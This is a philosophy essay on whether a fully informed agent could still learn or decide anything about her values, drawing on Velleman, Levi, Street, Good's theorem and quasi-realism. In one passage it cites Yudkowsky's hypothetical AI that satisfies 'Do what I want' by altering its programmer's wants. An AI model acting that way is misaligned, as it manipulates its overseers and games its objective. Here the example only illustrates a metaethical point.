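Suppose somebody who knows everything else about Mara tells her which project she will build, and she believes it. If she is steady, she will build the hospice whatever she hears, so "hospice" is the only prediction that can be true. If she is contrary, she will build the other project, so no prediction she hears can be true. If she is suggestible, she will build whichever project she hears named, so either prediction would be true.

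A contrary Mara cannot have full information of this kind. An observer who kept quiet might know what she would do, but nobody could tell her. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, mentions a related argument that people cannot predict their own decisions because they cannot account for the prediction's effect on their deliberation. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, considers the stronger claim that it may be impossible to predict an agent's free choice even with full information about the agent and the situation, and even if the agent doesn't choose at random.

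The suggestible case is close to Velleman's account of deciding in *Epistemic freedom* (1989). On his view, an intention is a belief that causes its own truth. If Mara wants to know what she is doing as she does it, and her other motives are almost balanced, then believing that she will build the hospice may be enough to make her build it, and the same goes for the school. She can therefore affirm either prediction without risk of being wrong, which is what Velleman calls epistemic freedom. He thinks people have this freedom even when their total evidence proves what they will do. In his example, a doctor may know where a nurse will take a patient, but would also be right if they predicted somewhere else, because the nurse goes where the doctor says.

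If Velleman is right, a fully informed Mara could know that she will build the hospice and still be free to conclude that she will build the school. Fernandes objects that this confuses Mara's evidence before and after she forms the belief that she will build the school. Afterwards, the belief itself and its power to make her act are good evidence for it, but beforehand she has no such evidence, so it is unclear what entitles her to form it. That seems a fair objection to Velleman's account of deciding, and it means he hasn't explained why a fully informed Mara would be free to form the belief.

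Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, holds that someone who is deliberating cannot already be certain what they will choose. Each option must be what he calls a "serious possibility", meaning that nothing they fully believe rules it out. If Mara is certain that she will build the hospice, the school is no longer an option for her and she has nothing to deliberate about. Levi also defends the stronger thesis that she should not even assign a probability, such as 60 per cent, to building the hospice while she is deciding.

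Levi's argument for this uses a bet. Suppose Mara has come to prefer the hospice, and someone offers her a ticket that pays £100 if she builds it. She can make sure of winning, so she should be willing to pay any price up to £100. If her probability for an outcome is the highest price she would pay divided by the prize, her probability of building the hospice is 100/100, or 1. She is then certain that she will build it, and the school is no longer an option. The only options left are the ones she would rationally choose anyway, so principles of rational choice never rule anything out. Levi thinks this would make them pointless, and concludes that she should not have had a probability for building the hospice.

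Hájek rejects the step from bets to probabilities, because a bet can change the thing it is about. He is confident he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he would probably lie awake worrying. He also thinks Levi confuses two meanings of "available", because someone can be certain they will order red wine and still be able to order white.

Most of Hájek's paper is about probabilities short of certainty, and he ends by saying that he is highly confident, but not certain, that he will choose the red. Full information would require certainty, so his point about being able to order the white matters most for Mara. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, develops the same thought, that an outcome can be certain without being beyond a person's control. In one of her cases, a close friend tells someone that they will decide to adopt a child. The person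 trusts the friend and is confident that the prediction is right, but doesn't yet see the reasons as the friend expects, and so still has to decide. As the person comes to see those reasons, their confidence in the prediction can only grow.

Hieronymi's explanation is that "Will I build the hospice?" and "Shall I build the hospice?" are different questions. Mara would answer the first using evidence and the second using considerations in favour of building it. This seems right, and it makes Levi's ban look too strict. A steady Mara could know what she was going to choose and still have to choose it. But the knowledge would not help her much. If an infallible friend told her that she would build the hospice, she could still reasonably ask why she should, because the prediction would not give her a reason to build it.

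There are three positions on whether a deliberating agent can be fully informed about her own choice. Levi thinks she cannot. On his view, if full information includes her choice, the fully informed agent in Carlsmith's argument has nothing left to decide. Velleman thinks she can, because her evidence doesn't bind her. Hájek and Hieronymi think she can as long as a prediction of her choice would still be true after she heard it, because knowing what she will do doesn't remove her ability to do otherwise or her need for a reason.

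A defender of the argument could avoid the dispute by leaving the agent's own choice out of full information. Premise (1) would then be false as it stands, but the missing fact could not have helped her decide. Most anti-realists could easily concede this, but it is harder for idealizing subjectivists, because on their view what ideal Mara ends up favouring is exactly what Mara wanted to know.

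## Truths about value that depend on the agent

According to premise (2), value anti-realism rules out facts about value that are independent of people's attitudes. This is easily confused with the stronger claim that there are no facts about value at all, which subjectivists and constructivists reject. On their views, Mara's attitudes can make it true that she has reason to do something.

Even when truths about value depend on the agent, she can be ignorant of many of them. *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010), a summary of Street's 2008 article, includes her example of a man who will die from a diseased leg unless a surgeon amputates it. He may have no desire to lose the leg, but he values his life, so he has a reason to have the operation. On Street's view, he had that reason even before anyone diagnosed the disease. If Mara is in a similar position, she could be missing something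 about value even if there are no mind-independent values.

### Street's constructivism

For Street, what Mara has reason to do depends on which judgements withstand scrutiny from her own standpoint. Mara's judgements, together with the facts about the world, have consequences for what else she has reason to do, whether or not she ever works them out. As Greif (2025) explains in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, Street does not use "scrutiny" to mean a psychological process.

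Street's simplest example is an organism that values only its own survival and comes across a poisonous plant. It has a reason not to eat the plant, even though it doesn't know the plant is poisonous. A second organism, which values only its own death, has a reason to eat the same plant. Neither is mistaken about what to value, because neither has another value that could count against the one it has. But each could be mistaken about the plant, and so about what it has reason to do.

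Street needs a rule connecting ends with means, and she holds that this rule is part of what it is to judge. This is her answer to the worry that the rule is an independent truth about reasons. In an example of Greif's, Joe claims to judge that he absolutely must be home by midnight, knows that he can't get there without the last train, and sees no reason to catch it. Street compares people like Joe to a "parent" who has no children. On her view, Joe hasn't broken a rule about reasons, because he isn't judging that he must be home.

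*Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout on Street, contains a good objection to this answer. Suppose Mara judges that she must get to Rome at once, and flying is the only way. From her standpoint she has a reason to fly, and Street concludes that she does have one. Now suppose Mara judges instead that her brother must get to Rome at once. From her standpoint he has a reason to fly, but it doesn't follow that he has one, since he may not care about Rome. The concept of judging is the same in both cases, so it can't be enough to justify the conclusion about Mara. Street also has to assume that people's reasons depend on their own standpoints and not on anybody else's, which is a substantive claim about reasons and undermines her claim to have assumed nothing of the kind. But a subjectivist who makes the assumption openly can still hold that Mara has reasons she doesn't know about.

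Street allows for a second kind of mistake, which need not involve any error about the outside world. Alex is deciding whether to smoke another cigarette. He enjoys smoking and values his long-term health, and he judges that the pleasure is worth the risk. But he also thinks he has strong reasons to finish certain projects in his seventies, which will require good health. By the standard of his other judgements, he is giving his health too little weight. Mara could be making a similar mistake if she leans towards the school while most of her other judgements, about pain and about what people owe the dying, favour the hospice.

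Greif doubts that Street can count this as a mistake. Suppose Alex sees all of it, says "To hell with it!" and goes on smoking. Perhaps he is underestimating how much he values his health, but perhaps he has stopped valuing it so much, in which case he has made no mistake. Greif argues that Street has no way of telling these cases apart, and so cannot claim that people ever make mistakes of this kind. The challenge is fair, but Greif's conclusion doesn't follow. There may be a fact about whether Alex has changed his values even if his smoking doesn't reveal it, and other evidence could. If he goes on planning for his seventies, and is upset when his doctor doubts that he will reach them, he probably hasn't given up the values that count against smoking.

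Another of Greif's objections is harder to answer. Suppose Mara reasons badly, wrongly concludes that her concern for the dying doesn't withstand scrutiny, and gives it up. Her standpoint has changed, so different reasons follow from it. If nothing in the new standpoint supports the old concern, she won't regain it even with full information. On Street's view, then, a mistake can change what Mara really has reason to do, and what she would learn from full information may depend on when she gets it.

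### When a person's judgements conflict

Mara's judgements conflict, so she needs to know what follows from a standpoint like hers. In an example from *Applications in Metaethics*, Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chilli, and also that she has conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. She has a fatal allergy to peanuts and doesn't know that the chilli contains them. If a conclusive reason for an end always gave her a conclusive reason for the necessary means, Beth would have conclusive reason both to eat the chilli and to leave it. Street's solution is that the deeper judgement takes priority. A judgement is deeper the more strongly Beth holds it and the more central it is to her other judgements. Presumably her judgement about living a long, healthy life is deeper, so she should leave the chilli.

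Without such a rule, the result can depend on where the agent starts. A man who values both smoking and his long-term health could start with health and conclude that he shouldn't smoke, or start with smoking and conclude that he needn't live so long. Street accepts that if the correct answer depended on that arbitrary choice, there would be no fact of the matter about his reasons. She therefore starts with his strongest judgements, because she thinks these are most truly his own. Greif replies that a man who starts with the weaker value may be valuing badly, but he is still valuing, so the rule cannot be part of what valuing is. That seems right too, and it leaves Street relying on another assumption about reasons.

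Even if Street is entitled to the rule, it may not help Mara. *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* lists three ways of handling a conflict on Street's view. Mara may already have an opinion, perhaps never put into words, about how much schooling is worth how much relief from pain. One of her two concerns may be more fundamental to her life. If neither is true, she has a genuine dilemma and may need to make what Street calls a radical choice, which rests on no reason. Street is reluctant to accept that a dilemma is genuine, because she suspects that many apparent ones come from a lack of knowledge. That is sensible advice for most people, but it can't help Mara if she is still torn when fully informed, because she isn't missing any facts.

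### Values as the output of a process

Mara's attitudes might fix an answer even if her present judgements don't include it. Someone who writes down a long division problem has fixed the answer before working it out, and perhaps people are unsure of their values in the same way. They already have some way of weighing considerations, noticing inconsistencies and revising their opinions, and what they value is whatever this process would eventually produce.

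In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against tying value to whatever a person happens to want. Toby Ord had suggested summarizing Yudkowsky's position as the claim that "I should X" means that I would attempt to X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point. He imagined an AI that follows the principle "Do what I want", which it could satisfy by altering its programmer to want something easier to supply. On his view, "should" refers to a particular computation, which stays the same even if the programmer's wants change. Likewise, a drug that made Mara indifferent to the dying would not make the hospice a worse project by the standard she is using now.

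Carlsmith doubts that people are already running any such determinate process. Anyone could learn the values of Clippy, an imaginary robot, by reading the instruction "maximize paperclips" in a particular part of its program. Human beings have no such part, just a tangle of beliefs, feelings and habits. Few people have an explicit plan for working out what they value, and if the rest have a plan, it must be implicit in that tangle.

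Mara would respond in some way to any fully specified situation, but Carlsmith points out that treating all these responses as carrying out one plan is a further step, since some of them may be noise or mistakes. In his example, the procedure Bob would set up for settling his values might depend on the weather, what he had for breakfast, or the order in which he had read certain books. Asking Bob which situation best represents his real plan doesn't help, because his answer might also depend on what he had for breakfast.

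The process is determinate once we include the weather and the breakfasts as inputs, but that doesn't give Mara an answer. Full information could give her a table of what she would conclude after every breakfast and every reading list. Suppose the hospice appears in 60 per cent of the rows and the school in 40 per cent. She then knows everything about how she would respond, but the table still doesn't show which response counts as hers. She can't go with the majority, because the percentages depend on how finely the table divides up the breakfasts. Where nearly all the rows agree, as they presumably do that Mara wouldn't spend the money on a statue of herself, Carlsmith's doubt matters less.

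### A dilemma about the fully informed agent

These views raise a problem for the idea that a person could know everything and then decide what to value. Either Mara's attitudes determine which project is more valuable relative to her, or they don't.

Suppose they do, and the answer is the hospice. That answer is then a fact about Mara, so full information includes it, provided that full information includes self-knowledge and logic. She therefore has nothing left to learn, but also nothing left to decide about what is valuable relative to her, although she still has to act on it.

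Now suppose Mara's attitudes don't determine which project is better for her. She then has something to decide, but her decision can't be a discovery, because there is no fact to discover.

The nothing-to-learn claim therefore seems true either way, at least about facts. The free-decision claim can be true only if Mara's attitudes leave the matter open, and for a subjectivist, whether they do depends on what she is like.

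Premise (3) also needs a small repair. It mentions only the risk of being wrong about an independent truth, but Mara could be wrong about a truth that depends on her own attitudes. That risk gives anyone with less than full information a good reason to hesitate. A fully informed agent doesn't face it, because she knows the dependent truths too, so step (4) still holds.

One objection to the dilemma is that Mara can change her attitudes. If she comes to care less about the dying, her earlier answer is out of date, so perhaps it was never fixed. People do have some power to change their attitudes. But if everything Mara now values favours the hospice, her values give her no reason to use that power to make herself favour the school. She would probably regard an offer to remove her concern for the dying much as she would regard one to remove her concern for her family. Carlsmith nevertheless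 thinks that people can reject even a perfectly determinate ideal self.

The circularity in ideal Mara's knowledge of what she favours is also a problem here, since she can't look up her conclusion before she has reached it. Street's view largely avoids this problem because the judgements that settle the matter are ones Mara already holds.

Mara's attitudes could also settle some questions and not others. They might make the hospice and the school both better than the statue without making either better than the other. The dilemma then applies to each question separately. She has nothing to decide about the statue, and nothing to discover about how the hospice compares with the school.

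### What information is worth

Whether Mara doesn't know her values or has no determinate values affects how much she could gain by learning more. The three cases below are invented, including the numbers for how valuable each project is relative to her.

Mara knows what she values, but she doesn't know whether the county is about to open a school of its own. Her school would be worth 10 if the county doesn't open one and 0 if it does, because hers would then stand empty. She thinks the two equally likely, and the hospice is worth 6 either way. If she has to choose now, the school has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so she builds the hospice and gets 6. If she can call the county first, she will build the school when it is worth 10 and the hospice otherwise. That gives her an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, which is 2 more than she would get without the call.

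Now Mara knows every fact about the town but isn't sure how much she cares about schooling. The school is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4. The hospice is again worth 6 either way. If she has to choose now, the school has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, so she builds it. If she can find out what she values first, her expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4. Self-knowledge is therefore worth 1.6 to her, even though she learns nothing new about the town.

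**No fact about her values.** Suppose the two valuations of the school are the same as before, but everything about Mara is compatible with both, so there is no fact about which is hers. Then 0.6 and 0.4 are no longer probabilities of anything, so she can't calculate an expected value, and introspection can't show her which valuation is hers. She could still give the valuations shares of 0.6 and 0.4, multiply as before and build the school, but those shares would be a compromise she chose. Shares of 0.3 and 0.7 would be no less accurate, and they would favour the hospice by 6 to 4.4.

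In the cases of uncertain facts and uncertain values, Mara does better on average by learning first. The statistician I. J. Good proved a general result of this kind in 1967. Suppose she can either choose now among some acts, A₁ to Aₙ, or first learn at no cost which of several possibilities, E₁ to Eₘ, is true. Write P(Eₖ) for the probability of Eₖ, and U(Aⱼ | Eₖ) for the expected utility of act Aⱼ if Eₖ is true. Good's theorem is that

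Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxⱼ U(Aⱼ | Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) × U(Aⱼ | Eₖ).

The left side is the value of learning first and then choosing the best act, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The left side can't be smaller, because Mara could ignore what she learned and do what she would have done anyway. It is larger if the information has any chance of leading her to a better act. Frank Ramsey had already found the result in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a 1931 article by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

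The theorem doesn't show that information is always worth having, a conclusion that *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls "clearly false." The paper examines what the proof presupposes. For example, the information must cost nothing, and acquiring it must not affect whether the acts succeed. The most important assumption for Mara is that her utilities stay fixed. The same U appears on both sides, so the proof uses one set of values to evaluate every choice.

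Carlsmith's example of a novel that turns altruists into egoists violates this assumption, even though the novel contains no falsehoods or plain errors of logic. Suppose that if Mara chose now, she would build the hospice, which she values at 6. After reading the novel, she would keep the money for herself, which she currently values at 0. Reading it uses none of her resources and gives her true information. She would still do worse by her present values if she read it first, though she might do better by the values she would have afterwards. Good's theorem doesn't specify which set of values she should use.

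So the figure of 8.4 for uncertain values is correct only if Mara discovers what she already values. If a year of introspection makes her care more about schooling, it has partly changed her values, and the calculation no longer describes what happened. Greif raises this difficulty about Alex, and Mara may find it just as hard to tell whether she has discovered her values or changed them.

The calculation also assumes a common scale for Mara's two possible sets of values. Suppose the figures of 2 for the school and 6 for the hospice mean only that the school would be a third as valuable to her as the hospice. Then 4 and 12 would express this equally well. With those figures, the expected value of the school is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, and that of the hospice is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 12 = 8.4, so she should now build the hospice if she can't learn more, even though neither of her possible rankings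 has changed. Self-knowledge would still be worth having, at 10.8 − 8.4 = 2.4, but its value and what she should do without it both depend on the scale.

A subjectivist could set the scale by finding something that Mara values equally on both hypotheses, such as a year of her own good health. That may be possible if her two candidate sets of values overlap a good deal, but it is much harder if the hypotheses differ about nearly everything she cares about.

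### Undiscovered and under-defined values

Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on moral anti-realism, thinks the phrase "moral uncertainty" covers several conditions worth separating. An agent may be unsure of their idealized values, meaning what they would value if they were perfectly wise and informed. If open-minded reflection would lead the agent to one particular set of values, they can discover those values. Gloor calls an agent's values under-defined if all the facts about their beliefs and psychology fail to single out one set. An agent may also be unsure whether moral realism is true.

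Gloor compares morality with athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter are both fit, and the question of which is really fitter may have no answer, however much we learn about physiology. An athlete still doesn't have to be indifferent between the two kinds of fitness. Someone can train for marathons and care a great deal about doing it well while knowing that a sprinter is not making a mistake.

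Gloor expects some under-definedness mainly because reflection involves many judgement calls. Mara would have to decide whom to consult, which arguments to take seriously and when to stop. If she made these decisions slightly differently, she might end up with different values, and nothing about her would make one outcome the right one. But Gloor doesn't think values are wholly under-defined. People often discover considerations they had overlooked and recognize them as important by standards they already had.

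Under-definedness comes in degrees, and it often makes no practical difference. Suppose the hospice is worth 6, and Mara's attitudes determine only that the school is worth somewhere between 7 and 10. There is no fact about the school's exact value, but she can choose easily. If the range were 2 to 10, it would include values on both sides of 6, and she would need the missing fact to choose.

Someone with limited information may not know whether her values are undiscovered or under-defined. Gloor also compares moral positions to mountains and ignorance to fog. While the fog lasts, Mara can't tell whether it hides one mountain or several. If it clears and she sees several, she has learned something useful, because she can stop looking for the one true mountain. Full information would include the fact that there are several.

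Gloor accepts that people whose values are still unsettled should keep looking until they are certain, because they gain if they find an answer and lose nothing if there isn't one. But Gloor doesn't accept this reasoning for people who already have firm convictions. Suppose Mara had committed herself to the hospice years ago, knowing that other reasonable people would choose the school. Open-ended reflection might leave her committed to the school instead, without any fact that made the new commitment more truly hers. By her present values that would be a loss, and Good's theorem gives her no reason to risk it, because the reflection would change her utilities as well as her information.

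## Doubting one's deepest values if values are attitudes

Subjectivists and constructivists hold that Mara's attitudes make some claims about value true, so they can say she might be wrong about which claims those are. Expressivists can't give this answer. On their view, "relieving severe pain matters more than schooling" expresses an attitude instead of describing a fact. It is then hard to see what Mara would be doubting if she accepted that claim and added, "I know all the facts, and I may still be wrong."

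Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, illustrates the difficulty by comparing a belief and a desire about a cat. Someone who believes that the cat is on the mat when it isn't is mistaken, whereas someone who merely wants it there may be disappointed but hasn't got anything wrong. If Mara's judgement about pain is more like a desire than a belief, her doubt needs an explanation.

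Premise (3) allows only two grounds for hesitating: the agent might learn something, or might be wrong about an independent truth. If Mara's remark makes sense without an independent truth, the premise leaves out a ground for hesitating. If it doesn't, a fully informed expressivist may have nothing left to doubt.

### Quasi-realism and improving changes

Early expressivists such as Ayer held that moral sentences are neither true nor false. Simon Blackburn thinks that ordinary moral talk is mostly fine as it is, and that philosophers should explain it rather than correct it. His project, quasi-realism, is to start with only attitudes and justify saying what realists say.

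Its first step is the deflationary notion of truth that Gibbard also accepts. The next is to treat "It is a fact that stealing is wrong" in the same way, as another expression of disapproval. Even "torture would be wrong if everybody liked it" can express disapproval of torture in all circumstances, including those in which people like it. If Mara is an expressivist, she can therefore say that pain matters more than schooling, whatever anyone thinks.

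David Lewis asked how a quasi-realist who echoes everything a realist says would still differ from one. As Schwarz explains in *Lewis on Quasi-Realism*, Blackburn answered that he wants to vindicate moral practice, not philosophical theories about it. Streumer (2025) argues in *Quasi-Realism for Realists* that reductive realists about normative properties can copy the quasi-realist's moves, and that the remaining difference between their view and expressivism is unimportant. Bex-Priestley thinks quasi-realism does differ from realism within moral practice, in how far people can doubt themselves.

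The steps about truth and fact don't explain doubt. If Mara thinks that pain matters more, these steps let her call this a fact. But as Gamester (2022) points out in *Fallibility without Facts*, they give her no way to understand the possibility that it isn't one.

In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn explains doubt by starting from qualities he admires in people who make judgements: information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. Other people's opinions suffer when those people lack these qualities, and it would be "unpardonably smug" to assume that his own don't. On this account, thinking that my judgement may be mistaken means thinking that some improvement in me, such as more information, would lead me to drop it. Blackburn compares this with inspecting a boat at sea, where a sailor has to stand on one part to examine another.

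This account works well for Mara as she is today. She might suspect that she would think differently about pain after a month in a classroom. Her doubt then consists of approving of that experience and believing that it might change her mind, neither of which requires an independent truth about value.

Improvement can also take several stages. Bex-Priestley imagines a great hall of possible observers, with the better informed further north and the more sensitive further east. Mara might admire Irene, an observer to her north-east. But Irene may admire somebody else, and Mara would presumably do well to trust Irene's judgement. The chain may end with an observer who wants no further change, or it may go on for ever or loop back on itself. If it never ends, what matters is whether Mara's judgement reaches a point where no further improvement would overturn it.

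### Egan's argument

Egan (2007), in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, accepts that this account handles many ordinary doubts. He argues that it fails for one kind of error:

1. A belief is stable if no series of changes that the believer would regard as improvements would lead the believer to abandon it.
2. Other people's stable beliefs can be mistaken.
3. On Blackburn's account, a belief of mine is mistaken only if some improving change would lead me to abandon it.
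4. So a mistaken belief of mine is not stable.
5. So none of my beliefs can be both stable and mistaken, although other people's can.

Egan calls a mistaken belief a fundamental error if it is stable, meaning that the person would never correct it through any changes that seemed to them to be improvements. The name is slightly misleading, because someone can be wrong about a fundamental question and still be able to correct the mistake.

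The perfectly coherent Caligula, who aims only to maximize suffering, illustrates step (2). Perhaps nothing he would count as an improvement would change his mind. On an expressivist view, Mara can still call him wrong, because she is expressing an attitude opposed to his, and she doesn't need his standards to do that. But when she examines her own stable belief, she has only her own standards to use, and the belief would pass them.

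So an expressivist seems to be guaranteed against a kind of error that everyone else can make, without having to examine any beliefs. That looks like the smugness Blackburn wanted to avoid. Egan presents this as an objection to quasi-realism, but someone who accepts the nothing-to-learn claim could welcome it. If Mara had made every improvement she could recognize, she could not coherently think that she was still wrong.

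### Which improvements remain

Full information alone doesn't get Mara that far. In Bex-Priestley's hall, it would take her to the north wall, but she could still move east. It covers only one item on Blackburn's list, so she could still improve in sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence.

Full information also removes some of those grounds for doubt. If Mara knows what it is like to die in pain, she has less need to imagine it, and if she knows every logical consequence of her views, she has found all their inconsistencies. But finding a conflict between two attitudes doesn't resolve it, and she could know exactly how much a patient suffers and remain unmoved, just as Nero knew what he was doing to his mother. A fully informed expressivist can therefore still think, "I may be too cold to judge this well."

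But Mara's information should also include what she would put first if she were less cold. If she would still put pain first, that particular doubt is settled. If she would switch to schooling, and she regards the change as an improvement, she has found a mistake by her own standards. In either case, she doesn't need to keep wondering.

Mara could still wonder whether greater sensitivity really is an improvement. On Blackburn's account, she decides this herself, based on what she admires. Her brother might think that sensitive people are sentimental and make poor judges. If expressivism is true, they could disagree without either of them having overlooked a fact. Mara can examine her admiration for sensitivity, but only by relying on other things she admires.

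Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, adds that the qualities people admire can conflict. Sensitivity might draw Mara towards a man in pain, while maturity might lead her to keep some distance from him. Blackburn's list doesn't rank these qualities, so Ridge appeals to the person's standards of judgement, which can include an order of priority. If Mara's standards don't contain one, she might know what she would conclude after each change without knowing which conclusion to trust. She could still have this doubt with full information, but she couldn't settle it by looking something up.

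Another weakness of the account is that low standards make stability easy. A man who admires only firmness can improve, by his own standards, only by becoming firmer, so all his opinions may already be stable. Mara can call him wrong, but he can't make sense of the thought that he is stuck in error.

### Could and would

Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused what is an improvement with what the believer would recognize as one. Blackburn accepts that a belief is true if no real improvement would undermine it, but not that it is true if nothing the believer could recognize as an improvement would undermine it. On the view he accepts, Mara has no special protection from error, because there may be improvements she would never recognize.

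Ridge agrees that Egan slips between these ideas, but neither he nor Sebastian Köhler thinks pointing this out is enough. As Bex-Priestley reports, Köhler objected in 2015 that Blackburn hadn't said what state of mind "I might be stably mistaken" expresses. For an expressivist, to call a change an improvement is to approve of it. So Mara would have to think both that her belief will survive every change she approves of and that it might not survive one of them. Köhler considers this inconsistent, just as it seems inconsistent to expect my roof to survive every storm while worrying that it might not survive one.

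Ridge thinks I can doubt my deepest values. He is extremely confident that his pen would fall if he dropped it, but he isn't certain, so he allows that a fairy might hold it up. The claim about what would happen concerns situations close to the actual one, while the claim about what might happen covers everything he hasn't completely ruled out. In the same way, he can believe that nothing he regarded as an improvement would lead him to deny that pleasure is sometimes good as an end, and still allow that some consideration, perhaps one he can't imagine, might do so.

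A critic could strengthen Egan's definition and call a belief hyper-stable if no improving change could possibly overturn it. Ridge concedes that nobody can consistently regard a belief as both hyper-stable and possibly mistaken, but he thinks the fault then lies with the believer's certainty and not with expressivism. He isn't even certain that anything is good, because able philosophers have argued for the error theory and it would be arrogant to give their arguments no weight.

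This is a good reply for ordinary people, but a much weaker one for a fully informed agent. Ridge's doubt depends on possibilities that the believer hasn't ruled out. A fully informed Mara knows how she would respond to every argument and every change, so if her judgement about pain is stable, she can be certain that it is. Most people would be wrong to be so certain, but she would be justified. If her information left out the facts about her own responses, she could doubt again, but then she would have something to learn.

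### A limit on self-doubt

Bex-Priestley argues that doubt has a limit even for people who aren't certain of anything. An expressivist must accept the conditional "necessarily, if my judgement is stable, then it is true". To deny it, Mara would have to think her judgement could survive every change she considers an improvement yet fail to survive some change she approves of. That is a contradiction, because the changes she approves of are the ones she considers improvements. She can see this without knowing whether any of her judgements are stable.

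Ridge had considered a similar move. He imagines a version of himself with a hyper-stable belief, and says he would judge this dogmatic self by his actual standards and find him overconfident. That doesn't fully answer Bex-Priestley, because the conditional also covers a belief that Mara holds now, by her present standards, and that is stable without her knowing it.

There may be another way to doubt a stable judgement. Ridge and Bex-Priestley both define stability by what a person would endorse at each stage. Suppose Mara now wants to become both better informed and more sensitive, but learning everything would make her so detached that she no longer saw sensitivity as an improvement. Her judgement might then survive every change she would endorse at the time, but not the combination she endorses today. She could regard that judgement as a mistake she would be stuck with. Bex-Priestley rules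 this out by assuming that people defer to the observers they admire. That assumption is reasonable for Irene, but much less obvious for a mind as strange as galaxy Joe's.

If the conditional holds, Bex-Priestley gives an expressivist three options. The first is to hope that everyone, including Caligula, would eventually reach the same conclusions. The second is to say that moral truth differs for people who would reach different conclusions, so Caligula isn't mistaken. The third, which Bex-Priestley prefers, is to say that Caligula is mistaken and accept the asymmetry. This is less arrogant than it sounds, because Mara can still doubt all her judgements and think other people are better at moral inquiry, though she can't coherently believe that her false judgements are beyond correction.

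The guarantee covers only the thinker at the time of thinking. Bex-Priestley says that it doesn't extend even to one's own past and future selves, whom one has to inspect like anybody else. This matters for idealizing subjectivism because, even if a fully informed Mara may be unable to regard her own stable judgements as mistaken, today's Mara can think that her future self might be mistaken. Egan's argument therefore gives her no reason to defer to her ideal self.

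Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, also denies that the asymmetry is a serious problem. He treats smugness as a conversational vice, which people avoid by being at least as open as they demand that others be. He sees little point in calling beings on a distant planet wrong if their moral outlook is completely alien, since we have no shared community with them to maintain. This shows that an expressivist needn't behave smugly, but it doesn't restore the thought that Mara might be permanently cut off from the truth. Lenman doesn't try to restore it, because he thinks expressivists can't regard that as a genuine possibility.

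Gamester is less willing to dismiss the thought that a judgement could survive every improvement and still be mistaken, which seems coherent even if no one compares Mara with other people. His own answer to the charge of smugness appeals to indeterminacy where reasonable outlooks disagree fundamentally. If Mara's brother would stably put schooling first, and his outlook is as reasonable as hers, there may be no fact about which of them is correct, so she has no advantage over him. This answer suits a comparison between pain and schooling rather well, but it doesn't deal with Caligula unless his outlook counts as reasonable too.

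Philosophers still disagree about whether expressivists should accept a limit at all. Judging by its title, Garrett Lam's *Making Quasi-Realists Admit of Fundamental Moral Fallibility* (2020) has the opposite aim to Bex-Priestley's. Chamberlain's *Moral realism, quasi‐realism and moral steadfastness* makes the limit look more natural. He argues that people are often rational to refuse to doubt obvious moral claims, even when they believe that many others disagree, and that quasi-realism can explain this while realism can't. But Mara's judgement is different, because it is far from obvious how much schooling is worth how much relief from pain.

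### How sure and how important

Perhaps Blackburn was wrong to explain doubt in terms of changes of mind. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, proposes that "I might be mistaken" simply expresses moral uncertainty. This is a promising account of doubt in a fully informed agent, who might know that nothing would change her mind and still be unsure. But expressivists then have to explain what moral uncertainty is, and Ridge's reply to Egan also relies on degrees of moral confidence that he doesn't explain.

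The difficulty is that a judgement about value varies in two ways. Mara can be more or less sure that something matters, and she can think it matters a lot or a little. Michael Smith argued in 2002 that a desire can't represent both, because it varies only in strength. In *Metaethical Implications* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord trace the argument to a 1990 textbook by Lars Bergström. Bykvist had earlier developed it with Jonas Olson.

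Suppose Mara is certain that comfort for the dying has moderate value, say 20. She is only 25 per cent confident that the independence children gain from schooling has great value in itself. It is worth 100 if it does and nothing if it doesn't, so its expected value is 0.25 × 100 = 25. A second Mara is certain that independence is worth exactly 25. If strength of desire is all there is to valuing, both may simply desire independence with strength 25.

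Yet if the doubtful Mara could settle her doubt before choosing, she would expect 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20 = 40 instead of 25. The certain Mara would gain nothing, because she would choose the school anyway. If a theory treats the two alike, we can't use it to work out whether Mara has anything to gain from further thought.

An expressivist might identify certainty with resistance to new information and reflection. MacAskill and colleagues object that this confuses confidence with stability. Someone whose strong opinions change with every newspaper she reads can be quite sure of each one while she holds it. Someone else might start with low confidence that insects have moral rights, study the question, and end up with the same low confidence on a firmer basis. The proposal does even worse at full information, where no new fact could move Mara, so she would count as certain, as far as information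 goes, even if she were evenly torn.

Another proposal uses desires about desires. The strength of Mara's desire to relieve pain would show how important she thinks relieving pain is, and the strength of her desire to have that desire would show how sure she is that it matters. But it isn't clear why the first shouldn't show certainty and the second importance. And if a demon threatened to hurt her family unless she wanted to keep all her promises, she would badly want to have that desire without becoming any surer that promises matter.

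Lenman adds a belief to the desire. On his view, Mara's confidence that something is wrong is her confidence that an improved version of herself would disapprove of it, and its importance is how strongly that version would disapprove. This separates confidence from importance, but it also implies that a fully informed Mara has no moral uncertainty, because she knows what the improved version would think. MacAskill and colleagues reply that for any factual description of an improved self, Mara can still be unsure whether what it approves of is right. If so, Lenman's account leaves out the moral uncertainty that could remain once she was fully informed.

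Ridge tried to fill this gap in 2007 by making moral confidence depend partly on how strongly a person wants to do what such an adviser would approve of, relative to their other desires. But then falling in love would make people less sure of their moral views, because their other desires had grown. If confidence depends instead on the absolute strength of the desire, a depression that weakens all of someone's desires would make them less sure of their moral views. Ridge has since revised his theory, and in 2015 he was cautiously optimistic that the new version could do better.

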